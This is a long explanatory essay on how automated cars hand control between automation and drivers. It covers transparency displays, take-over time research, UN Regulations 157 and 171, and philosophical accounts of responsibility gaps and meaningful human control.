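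The experiment compared two sets of pictures, so a plain spoken instruction might have worked better than either. It also measured people's understanding rather than their driving. In a later test, 18 people in virtual reality saw a cabin whose lighting changed colour with the mode. They generally understood the lighting, but some doubted that they would know what to do, since the colour didn't indicate a task. A constant signal for the mode and explicit instructions for drivers who are still learning therefore work better together.

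To keep the choices few, MEDIATOR's final design offers drivers a single "Piloted" mode that covers both driver standby and time to sleep. The cabin is bright purple in standby and dark purple when the driver may sleep, and the system switches from standby to sleep automatically. A tired driver could easily miss the difference and fall asleep during standby, leaving her unready to take over when needed. A message such as "You may sleep until 2:40" would be much harder to misread.

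### How long it will last

A driver can plan if the system tells her how long she has before she must take over. She might sleep if she has forty minutes, or finish an email if she has four. The information comes too late if she has less time left than she needs to get ready to drive.

MEDIATOR's display shows the time budget as a strip of road, coloured by mode, with the minutes left in the current mode and the minutes available in the next one. Van Grondelle and colleagues report that the display helped drivers anticipate changes and could help them plan other activities. Some people could not explain all its parts, but understanding seemed to improve with use in a German simulator study.

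A single number doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose the best estimate is 40 minutes, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the system displayed 40 minutes, that would be too long on half of all journeys, while 32 minutes would be too long on only about one in twenty. A driver who intends to sleep needs the more cautious figure.

### Why the system proposes a change

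If a system gives its reason, the driver can check its judgement against what she can see or feel. In lecture slides published by the University of Tsukuba (2016), Inagaki gives the example of a warning system that tells a driver to stop. If a car is passing, she may wonder whether the warning is about that car or another one, and if she sees no car, she may doubt the system. The message "A car is coming from the right" removes the ambiguity.

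Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages about automatic braking on 64 students in a driving simulator at Stanford University. The students steered, but the car braked by itself for hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. One group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth neither. Students who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both. The reason by itself made no difference to this measure, but students who heard a reason accepted the system more.

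Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was responsible, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. If so, an incomplete message can be worse than no message.

The evidence for this is fragile. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions, and only this one differed significantly. Its test statistic implies that chance alone would produce an effect this large about 1.1% of the time, but a standard correction for six comparisons would require less than 0.84%. The paper also reports that the combined message made drivers more anxious, but its published scores indicate less anxiety on the scale it describes.

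In an experiment described in the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers*, explanations promoted trust only when the car gave them before acting. The experiment also tested explaining afterwards, giving no explanation and asking permission.

People most want explanations when there is least time to give them. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) cites a study in which people saw more need for an explanation after a near-crash than in ordinary driving. In an emergency, the car should tell the driver only what she must do and explain why later. A late explanation may not increase her trust, but she can use it to challenge a mistake or to learn what the automation can't handle. In another simulator experiment, drivers learned the system's limits better if their takeover requests included the trigger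 and the reason. Most of these drivers could later take over in time when the request failed to appear, and they had fewer collisions than drivers who had received other kinds of request.

### How sure the system is

A driver who knows that the automation is performing poorly can put down her phone and watch the road. A confidence display warns her too late if the reading drops only when the automation fails.

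*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), by Johannes Beller and colleagues, tested a symbol, a confused face with open palms, that signalled when a car's automation was uncertain. Participants did other tasks while a highly automated car drove in a simulator, and only some of them were shown the symbol. When the automation failed, those shown the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is the time left before an impact if nobody changes course. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, yet trusted it more. This is good evidence against a carmaker's worry that admitting uncertainty will put customers off.

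In another simulator study, a display showed drivers the automation's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number. The drivers took over control more safely, but the display raised their workload and interfered with their other tasks.

A confidence display can also draw attention away from the road. Researchers compared three displays in a simulator with 24 experienced and 24 novice drivers. The first showed only whether the automation was on. The second added takeover requests and information about the automation's capability, and drivers using it paid less attention to signs of trouble ahead and prepared for trouble less often. The third also showed the surrounding traffic, and drivers using it prepared more often and kept the largest safety margin. A display of the automation's state may therefore need to direct drivers' attention back to the road.

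None of these displays can show an error that the system doesn't detect, such as when the camera system classifies the unlit trailer as empty road. A driver who has learned to rely on the symbol may then be less watchful than one who never had it.

### The three levels of agent transparency

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the best-known model of what a machine should show its user in 2014. They based it on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, has three matching levels:

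- **Level 1:** the machine's goals, current state and actions
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, including the constraints it is working under
- **Level 3:** the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are

The levels are cumulative, so a display at level 3 includes the other two. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes a display for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The display showed the robot's resources (level 1), its priorities in following the squad (level 2), and the effect on its future resources, including the uncertainty (level 3).

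On the motorway, level 1 covers who is steering, level 2 the reason for an offer, and level 3 the time budget and the system's confidence. Designers can use the model to notice what they have left out, but it doesn't rank the levels by urgency. A driver who wakes with two minutes left needs to hear the time budget before any reasoning.

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, eight of which used this model. Transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The motorway offer resembles the first situation. However, over half of the experiments were military and only two concerned automated cars. The results also varied with the task and with how well designers had fitted the new information into the main display. In a later dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human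 Performance in Supervisory Control*, Van de Merwe found a similar pattern in ship collision avoidance, where transparency affected awareness and performance but not workload.

More levels of transparency don't reliably give better results. When army researchers compared displays with increasing amounts of information, trust rose only in the group that saw the machine's state and reasoning without its projections. Awareness and workload didn't differ between the groups.

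Higher trust can also be harmful. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This overreliance may help explain why Mirsky and colleagues report no consistent benefit from explanations. On the motorway, the message "Your eyes are closing" could make a wide-awake driver with narrow eyes doubt herself. Designers should therefore test explanations on wrong recommendations as well as right ones, and count how often drivers reject the wrong ones.

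### When information becomes a burden

In a Japanese simulator experiment on level 2 automation, drivers had to answer the system's questions about the traffic and the control of the car. Drivers who talked with the system had significantly more collisions and reacted more slowly to events that required them to intervene, although the researchers had expected conversation to keep drivers mentally involved. The researchers suggest that drivers may overestimate how much they learn about the road from conversation.

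Speech doesn't always make driving less safe. In a MEDIATOR simulator study with 24 participants, a trivia game didn't reduce fatigue, but eye tracking suggested that it helped drivers stay aware of the road. In another study of 24 people, conversational voice assistants led to better driving than other designs. These experiments used different tasks, so they can't show exactly when talking becomes dangerous. A sensible precaution is for the system to stop talking when a hazard appears and never require an answer while the driver has to act.

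Speech is also slow. At 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes nearly three seconds to say, and a car at 110 km/h travels about 85 metres in that time. Koo's car gave its message about a second before it braked, so drivers probably heard the end of the sentence after braking had begun. Vibration or a light at the edge of vision can be faster, but drivers have to learn what these signals mean.

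### MEDIATOR's guidelines for the interface

Van Grondelle and colleagues try to balance transparency against information load. Their main recommendations on what to show are:

- Show the current mode continuously throughout the cabin, with amber for assisted driving and purple for piloted driving.
- Show the time left in the current mode and the time available in the next one.
- Give the reason for a change before it happens.
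- Put any countdown in the driver's line of sight, for example as lights on the steering wheel.
- Use sound and touch as well as light when a request is urgent.
- Give inexperienced drivers explicit text, speech or icons.
- Use the same colours and the same sequence for transfers in every make of car.

The designers chose amber for drivers who must supervise because it looks bright and attracts attention, while purple attracts less. They avoided red and green because drivers already associate those colours with other meanings. A common colour code across brands limits how far carmakers can distinguish their products, but it protects anyone who rents or borrows a car.

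The evidence for the individual recommendations is uneven. In a simulator study, 67% of 24 participants liked lights on the steering wheel best, but the differences in usability scores weren't statistically significant. On Italian roads, the cabin lighting was sometimes hard to see, and the front display didn't get distracted drivers' attention, though other signals did. Participants also complained that the reason for a takeover wasn't always clear and that offers prompted by text messages came too often. None of the recommendations sets a pass mark, so a carmaker could follow them all without showing that drivers know who is steering.

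### What everyone else needs to know

A display that suits a driver would be almost useless to a crash investigator. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union. An unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road, with no witnesses. Investigators would need to know what the car observed and which road rules it acted on. Omeiza and colleagues divide the people who need explanations into end users (including pedestrians), technical staff, and regulators and insurers.

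They found no standard for explanations in automated driving. IEEE 7001, a general standard on the transparency of autonomous systems completed the same year, partly fills the gap. It sets levels of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5, for each of five groups. The table applies these groups to the motorway car.

| Group | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Who is steering, for how long, why and how surely | Before and during the drive |
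| The public and bystanders | Whether the automation is driving, and what data the car collects about them | When they meet the car |
| Safety certifiers | Thresholds, the rule that assigns control, and test results for each group of drivers | Before approval |
| Incident investigators | Timed records of readings, offers, responses and transfers | After a crash |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Evidence that they can explain and test in court | During a case |

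Level 1 requires giving users information such as a manual. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs.

Because each group has its own scale, a carmaker can't use an excellent display for drivers to hide missing records for investigators. The standard lets others decide which level a product must reach. They shouldn't assume that the highest level is best for a driver, since a continuous explanation could distract her. It is probably safer for her to ask what the car would do if she fell asleep before a trip than while driving at 110 km/h.

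### Drivers who game the criteria

A driver who knows how the system measures fitness may be able to deceive it. To keep driving, she can force her eyes open when she expects a check, or understate her sleepiness when prompted to rate it. To rest, she can pretend to be drowsy so that the automation takes over.

Keeping the criteria secret gives limited protection, because drivers can discover them by trial and error. Some Tesla owners worked out that their cars checked for hands by sensing force on the steering wheel, and attached weights to it. In 2018 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered a company to stop selling a device made for this purpose. A measure that is hard for an unfit driver to fake is a better defence than a secret one. For example, a driver who is half asleep will find it harder to keep looking at the right hazards than to hang a weight on the wheel.

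Complete secrecy would also harm honest drivers. If the system wrongly refuses to let someone drive, she needs to know whether the camera misread her eyes or lost sight of them behind her glasses. The car can tell her what kind of evidence it used, such as long eyelid closures, without showing a live score that she could learn to keep just above the threshold. Certifiers and investigators, however, need to know the exact threshold.

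## Handing control back to a person who can use it

Telling a driver clearly that she must take over in two minutes is of little use if she needs five minutes to wake up. "Ought implies can", a principle that philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant, holds that a person has a duty to do something only if she can do it. Designers therefore can't give a driver a duty to take over just by writing it into the manual. They must also leave her with enough time and in a fit state to do it.

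People are sometimes at fault for being unable to take back control. A driver who drinks while the automation is driving can't take over safely, but she had a duty to stay sober and could have kept it. It is harder to fault a driver who dozes off on standby, because many people would doze after an hour with nothing to do. Banks, Shaw and Large argue in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* that designers have a moral responsibility to consider how a system affects its driver, since partial automation relies on people who may be ill-prepared to step in.

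### From the warning to stable control

Suppose the driver is on standby at 110 km/h, reading email on her phone, when the car issues a transition demand, its request that she take control back. She has to:

1. notice the warning and recognise it as a request to drive
2. look up at the road
3. work out which lane is closed and whether a lorry is beside her
4. decide whether to brake, steer or do both
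5. put down the phone, take the wheel and find the pedals
6. keep the car steady in its lane

The steps overlap, so her hands may reach the wheel before she understands the traffic. Researchers usually stop timing at the driver's first steering or braking movement. One common criterion is turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10% of the way, which a startled driver could do before she has seen the closed lane.

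Banks and colleagues cite research in which drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. They also cite evidence that most errors occur in the first seconds after a take-over.

A quick response can even be a sign of trouble. In several experiments, people with little time or a high mental workload responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of the research, lists fatigue and alcohol among the factors that affect how well people control the car after taking over, but not among the main influences on take-over time. A system that measured only how quickly a tired driver took the wheel could therefore wrongly judge her ready.

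### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of take-over times, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Those drivers probably didn't need that long, since people who have time tend to check their mirrors and adjust their seats first.

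The table shows how each factor changed the average, in seconds. The direct comparisons varied one factor within an experiment, while the statistical model used all the studies and adjusted for other differences between them.

| Factor | Direct comparisons | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or a less urgent situation | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 | +0.20 |
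| Adding sound to the warning | −1.41 | −0.51 |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 | Not included |
| Having had closed eyes beforehand | +1.19 | Not included |

The two methods give the same direction for each effect they both estimate, but different sizes for the effects of a handheld device and a warning sound. The direct comparisons for sound and closed eyes use five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers shouldn't use handheld devices if they might have to take over urgently.

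Average response times can't show whether a time budget is safe, because crashes depend on the slowest responses. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread between drivers (correlation 0.82). The averages leave out people who never responded, so they make drivers look faster than they were. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone. Zhang and colleagues say their results are unsuitable for recommending a safe time budget.

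Take-over time measures how quickly drivers resume control, not how well they do it. A review of eleven studies linked giving drivers more time to slower but better take-overs, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reports the same pattern. A carmaker that treated a low take-over time as a target could therefore make take-overs worse by rushing drivers.

None of these figures applies to a driver woken from sleep. Closing one's eyes isn't the same as sleeping, and many studies didn't record how drowsy their participants were. People who have just woken have sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and poor performance that usually fades within about half an hour and tends to be worse after deep sleep or too little sleep. A shift worker may therefore be able to hold the wheel seconds after the car wakes her and still drive badly several minutes later. MEDIATOR's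 time-to-sleep case needs evidence from people woken from sleep.

### The hardest moments and the least practice

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies the designers couldn't solve. Because the automation does the routine work, the operator gets little practice for those emergencies. James Reason, who studied human error, called this a catch-22 in 1987, because operators can take over only if they have practised a task that the automation normally does for them.

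This problem remains when automation becomes more reliable, because take-overs become rarer and the person is less practised at each one. On a motorway, the automation drives the easy forty minutes and returns control at the roadworks, where the lanes are narrow and traffic is merging.

Even trained pilots can lose control of an aircraft when automation hands it back to them, as happened on Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of the Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) attributes the crash to a mismatch between how the crew understood the situation and how the automated systems represented it.

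People are also bad at watching for rare problems. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked observers to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Drivers see a more varied scene, but the MEDIATOR simulator study described earlier also found that people supervising automation glanced at fewer hazards.

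A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 is consistent with this research. A Tesla with its driver-assistance system on hit a lorry's trailer that was crossing the road. The car did not brake or warn the driver, and he did not try to avoid the trailer. According to Banks and colleagues, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. He could have been watching the road without holding the wheel, but the US road safety regulator concluded that something had probably distracted him for an extended period.

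Young and Stanton propose a "cliff-edge" principle, under which designers should leave people in control until automation can do the whole task perfectly, and then switch straight to full automation. Until then, designers should use the automation's sensors to help people drive. For example, a system could tell the driver that she is too close to the car ahead instead of controlling the distance itself.

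Young and Stanton's proposal would keep alert drivers practised and involved, but information can't help someone who has fallen asleep. They also acknowledge the objection that waiting for perfect automation could lead to more deaths if imperfect automation were already safer than human drivers. A compromise is to permit automation that sometimes returns control to the driver, as long as it can stop the car safely when nobody takes over.

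### Two regulations, two uses of ten seconds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) applies this compromise to automated lane keeping on motorways, where the automation drives and the driver may do other things. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024), the car only assists the driver, who must keep supervising.

| | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
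| What starts the warnings | The automation needs to hand over, or the driver is unavailable | The driver's hands are off the wheel or her eyes off the road for 5 seconds |
| When they become more intense | Within 4 seconds | Within 3 seconds for eyes, 10 for hands |
| When the car starts to stop | No sooner than 10 seconds after the transition demand | No later than 10 seconds after the first intensified warning |
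| What follows | The automation stays off until the next engine start | After more than one such stop, the assistance stays off until the next engine start |

Regulation 157 gives the driver ten seconds to prepare to take over, although the car may stop sooner if it has a severe failure. Regulation 171 also uses a ten-second period, but to limit how long a car can go unsupervised. Under its basic timings, a driver could look away for 18 seconds before the car had to begin stopping. At 110 km/h, the car would travel 550 metres in that time.

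Regulation 157 calls the stop a minimum-risk manoeuvre. When the car knows about an event in advance, such as roadworks on its map, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres during the ten-second wait and nearly 120 more while braking at 4 m/s², the highest rate the rule normally allows. Unless it slows down first, it has to alert the driver at least 420 metres before the roadworks. When the event is unexpected, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects it.

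The regulation also requires the car to suspend films or email on its own screens when it demands a take-over. But the driver may still be holding a phone, and holding a device is one of the factors that slow people most.

If the driver takes the wheel in response, the automation releases control only after confirming that she is attentive. She passes this check if she looks at the road or the mirrors, or turns her head towards the driving task, so a driver who has just woken could pass by staring ahead. The rule also lets a driver take control without this check if she holds the wheel and brakes harder than the automation.

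The automation must warn a driver who shows fewer than two signs of availability in 30 seconds, such as blinking or moving her head. If she doesn't respond within 15 more seconds, it issues a transition demand. These rules suit driver standby, but in the time-to-sleep case the warnings would keep waking the driver.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the regulation's top speed for automated lane keeping from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h and added lane changes. In June 2026 the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules adopted a broader framework for automated driving, as S&P Global reported in *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). The framework sets common requirements for safety, validation and monitoring after cars go on sale.

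*UN R171* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024) summarises a first series of amendments to the UN's driver-assistance regulation, which provides for manoeuvres that the car starts itself and lets some systems skip requests to hold the wheel. *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) records that a UN working group sent a second series to a vote in June 2026. Norway's representative welcomed the second series' better driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving would bring assistance too close to automation. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules. The task force's chair replied that the new series added uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems.

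Another proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble motorways without asking drivers to hold the wheel. The working group amended the proposal in May and sent it to a vote in November 2026. Although holding the wheel doesn't prove that a driver is attentive, a driver who has let go must take hold of it again during any take-over.

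### Drivers who are slower than average

Suppose drivers need an average of 6 seconds to be ready to take over, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. These figures are invented, but the assumed distribution has the long tail of slow responses typical of reaction times. If the system allowed only the average of 6 seconds, about 41% of take-overs would need more time. Allowing 10 seconds would reduce that share to about 9%, and reducing it to 1% would require about 16 seconds.

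Some drivers face more risk than others because they are consistently slower to take back control. A driver with stiff shoulders, for example, may be slow to reach the wheel every time, however alert she is. A limit based on the average makes her bear much of the risk so that other people can use the automation on more roads. Banks and colleagues cite Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, who found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when they could choose their own pace. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should plan for this whole range, not for the median driver.

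Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on take-over time, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70, so a longer limit for everyone over a certain age wouldn't solve the problem. Older drivers may react more slowly but choose to take over sooner. A car could instead learn how long each driver takes, provided it didn't rely on practised take-overs, which tend to be faster.

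A 16-second budget at 110 km/h requires the car to predict the need for a handover almost 500 metres ahead. If it can't, it should restrict what the driver may do or not offer standby on that road. Drivers who can retake control quickly would lose some convenience, but that is a smaller burden than exposing slower ones to more danger.

### Requirements for a fair handover

A mediating system that returns control should meet three requirements:

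- **A time budget set by slower drivers.** Tests should measure the time until drivers steer steadily, include sleep-deprived people and drivers with limited movement, and count anyone who doesn't respond as a failure. They should use each person's first take-over. The carmaker has to state and justify the share of drivers that the budget covers.
- **A check of readiness before the transfer.** The driver should look at the road and mirrors for several seconds, and steer steadily while the automation still supports her. Regulation 157 already allows steering support to fade gradually after a transfer. If she deliberately overrides the automation, the car can require a firmer movement when she isn't looking at the road.
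- **A safe fallback that doesn't depend on the person.** The car should be able to reach a hard shoulder or another safe place. Regulation 157 permits a stop in the car's own lane if the car can't change lanes, which leaves a stationary vehicle in traffic. A car that can't stop safely on the next stretch shouldn't let its driver sleep there.

### Whether a fallback invites inattention

A driver who knows that the car will stop by itself has less reason to respond to a takeover request. The introduction to Regulation 171 raises a similar concern, that drivers will supervise a system less as it improves and may even mistake it for full automation. Zhang and colleagues found that people use extra time when they have it, but this is weaker support because the drivers may have spent that time preparing.

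But removing the fallback wouldn't make people attentive. Mackworth's observers missed signals with no machine to cover for them, and the Tesla driver in Florida apparently stopped supervising a car that then failed to brake. None of this evidence compares the same drivers with and without a fallback, so it can't rule out that having one makes people somewhat less attentive. Removing the fallback would make sense only if that loss of attention caused more harm than the fallback prevents.

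Designers can instead make ignoring a warning inconvenient. Both regulations do this by keeping the system off, after the first stop for automated lane keeping and after repeated stops for driver assistance. Having to pull over and restart her car gives a driver a reason to respond to the next warning.

The objection matters most for driver assistance, because its fallback works only when the driver stops responding. If the camera mistakes an unlit trailer for empty road, the fallback won't stop the car. Manufacturers should tell drivers about this limit plainly, since a driver who expects the car to correct every mistake may look up too late.

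## Accountability: who answers for a transfer of control

Suppose the car wakes the driver before the roadworks, assesses her as fit to drive and transfers control to her. She is still groggy, drifts out of her lane and hits a road worker. The police will probably investigate her first because she made the last steering movement, but she was steering only because the mediating system had decided that she could.

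### A third decision

Investigators of an ordinary crash examine how the driver drove and, if the car has automation, how the automation drove. In this crash, the automation drove faultlessly until the handover. Investigators need to explain the decision to transfer control, which neither the driver nor the automation made.

The people who shaped that decision were not present when it was made. A supplier trained the camera's software, engineers set the fitness threshold, managers approved it and a regulator accepted the tests. Each has a plausible defence. The supplier, for instance, sold a camera that measures eyelids and never claimed the camera could detect whether someone was fit to drive. The same people also shape decisions not to transfer control, as when the system leaves a drowsy driver at the wheel.

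Suppose a carmaker's vehicles carry out a million handovers a year, and the fitness check wrongly passes an unfit driver in one of every 10,000. The carmaker can then expect about 100 handovers to unfit drivers a year, although it can't know which drivers they will involve. If one leads to a crash, it may look like the result of one person's bad driving.

### Four kinds of responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people can fairly be blamed for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it, which is difficult when the machine learns from experience. In his view, society would have to give up either such machines or the practice of holding people responsible for them.

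A mediating system may not learn anything after it leaves the factory, so Matthias's argument doesn't always apply to it directly. But in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues point out that responsibility gaps can also arise because a system is opaque or because many people contribute to it. Both conditions are likely when one company's camera feeds another company's decision logic.

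*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. The table applies them to the crash at the roadworks.

| Gap | What is missing | At the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | The driver was barely awake, and no engineer knew that this transfer would fail |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand their own part and explain it to each other | The driver can't tell the worker why she was steering |
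| Public accountability | An explanation that public bodies owe to citizens | The regulator can't explain why it accepted the fitness check |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and motivated to meet them | The engineers treated the threshold as a matter of comfort and never asked whom it might injure |

Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. Making the car's software a legal person might settle who pays the road worker, but it wouldn't explain the transfer of control or make the next one safer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject purely technical or legal fixes, along with the views that the gap can't be solved or doesn't exist.

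### Meaningful human control

One proposed solution is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners feared that a person could be part of the chain of decisions without having any real influence. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed the idea into a theory with two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

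Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. A mediating system that tracks safety would decide differently if the driver were less fit to drive, but not if she were wearing a hat.

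Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does. It isn't enough for one person to understand the system and another to accept the responsibility.

In this theory, the "system" includes people, roads and traffic law as well as the car. Designers and lawmakers can have some control over a car without steering it, if it responds to their reasons. To have control in this sense, a driver needs more than a car that obeys her steering.

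### A car with two driving modes

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) apply both conditions to cars whose driver can hand control over to automation. Their main example is the 2016 crash in which a Tesla hit a lorry's trailer.

Tracing can fail in such a car when the maker knows the automation's limits but uses terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver. The driver may accept that responsibility while overestimating what the car can do or his own ability to step in. The Tesla driver may have had no training in supervising automation, and the name "Autopilot" may have misled him about how much supervision the system needed.

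For tracking, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how closely they bear on the car's behaviour. An intention to brake is proximal, a plan to get home safely is more distal, and a society's traffic rules are more distal still. The Tesla responded well to proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked. It failed to respond to his plan to arrive safely, because it didn't detect the trailer. It also didn't detect that he wasn't going to intervene, so it never slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

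A mediating system is meant to prevent that second failure. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the car more responsive to people's reasons. For example, a car that stops because its driver has passed out is doing what he would want, even though he isn't controlling it at that moment.

They also offer a simple rule for conflicts. The car follows the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. They illustrate it with two imaginary drivers who come upon the same wreck on a foggy night:

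- Lucy dislikes automation and is steering by hand. The car lets her, until it swerves around a wreck that she hasn't seen. Her wish to steer conflicted with her plan to get home safely.
- John is using the automation and doesn't want to stop and help. The car disables his wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and assist, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

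Lucy's car acts much like emergency braking. John's is harder to defend, since he can't cancel the intervention and his own driving isn't the danger. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they aren't recommending such a car, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. The tracking condition therefore permits very different answers about who may overrule whom.

The transfer at the roadworks probably fails both conditions. The car responded to the driver's willingness to take the wheel but not to her plan to get home. She may have known she was responsible for her driving but not how easily a person who has just woken can pass the fitness check. The engineers may have known about this weakness in the check and assumed she was responsible.

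### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work on.

- The system has an explicit *moral* operational design domain, which covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. A rule that an emergency takeover must end at the nearest safe place would belong here.
- People and machines have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what. Mode confusion is a sign that this property is missing.
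- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Each action of the machine has an explicit link to a decision by a person who was aware of their moral responsibility. For a transfer of control, an outsider should be able to get from the transfer to the threshold behind it, and from there to whoever approved that threshold.

The third property comes from Flemisch and colleagues, who hold that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

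> ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A sleeping driver can't drive, so by this rule she can't be responsible for driving. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) calls responsibility "nominal" when a manufacturer or the law assigns it to a driver who can't reasonably carry it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only people can be responsible. A mediating system may have the ability and authority to transfer control, but designers, managers or other people must bear the responsibility for using them. A maker that gives the system more authority should therefore take on a larger share of the responsibility.

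Researchers from several fields developed the properties through discussion and illustrated them with two imagined systems, an automated car and software that screens job applicants. The researchers have not yet shown that using the list helps a team build a safer product or leave fewer crashes unexplained.

### Putting a number on tracking

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, tried to measure tracking. In their simulation, an automated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and dislikes being followed for long. Each possible path, T, gets a score:

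> S(T) = B(w) × Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(T)

Sᵢ(T) is how well the path suits person i, from 0 to 1, averaged over the manoeuvre. The weight wᵢ is that person's importance, and the weights add up to 1. B(w) is a balance factor, which is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when any weight is 0. If the current path's score falls below 0.7, the car looks for alternatives.

With equal weights, overtaking illegally with the smallest gap scored best of the four paths, and staying behind the cyclist scored worst. Different weights put other paths first. Anyone who objects to the close pass can see which weights and assumptions led to it, but the score doesn't establish that the close pass is right.

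The balance factor multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number, so it can't change which path ranks first unless it reduces them all to zero. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the paper gives the factor as 0.487, but the published formula gives about 0.40. Averaging over time is a more serious safety problem, because a second of high risk can have little effect on the average for an otherwise safe half-minute.

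The researchers wrote the three people's reasons as formulas, based partly on behavioural studies, and didn't ask real cyclists to rate the paths. A similar score for transfers of control would need formulas for the driver's wish to keep driving and for other road users' interest in her being awake.

### Is there really a gap?

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. If a machine causes harm, they argue, either nobody is to blame or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine. They think the real problem is that a machine may expose people to more risk than is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), they describe a "control gap" as a mismatch between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it should have.

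This objection fits the 100 wrong transfers well. Before they know who will be hurt, the maker and the regulator can judge whether one error in 10,000 is acceptable. If it isn't, they are at fault for all 100, including those that end without a crash. If it is, and everyone took proper care, the road worker's injury may be a misfortune for which nobody deserves blame.

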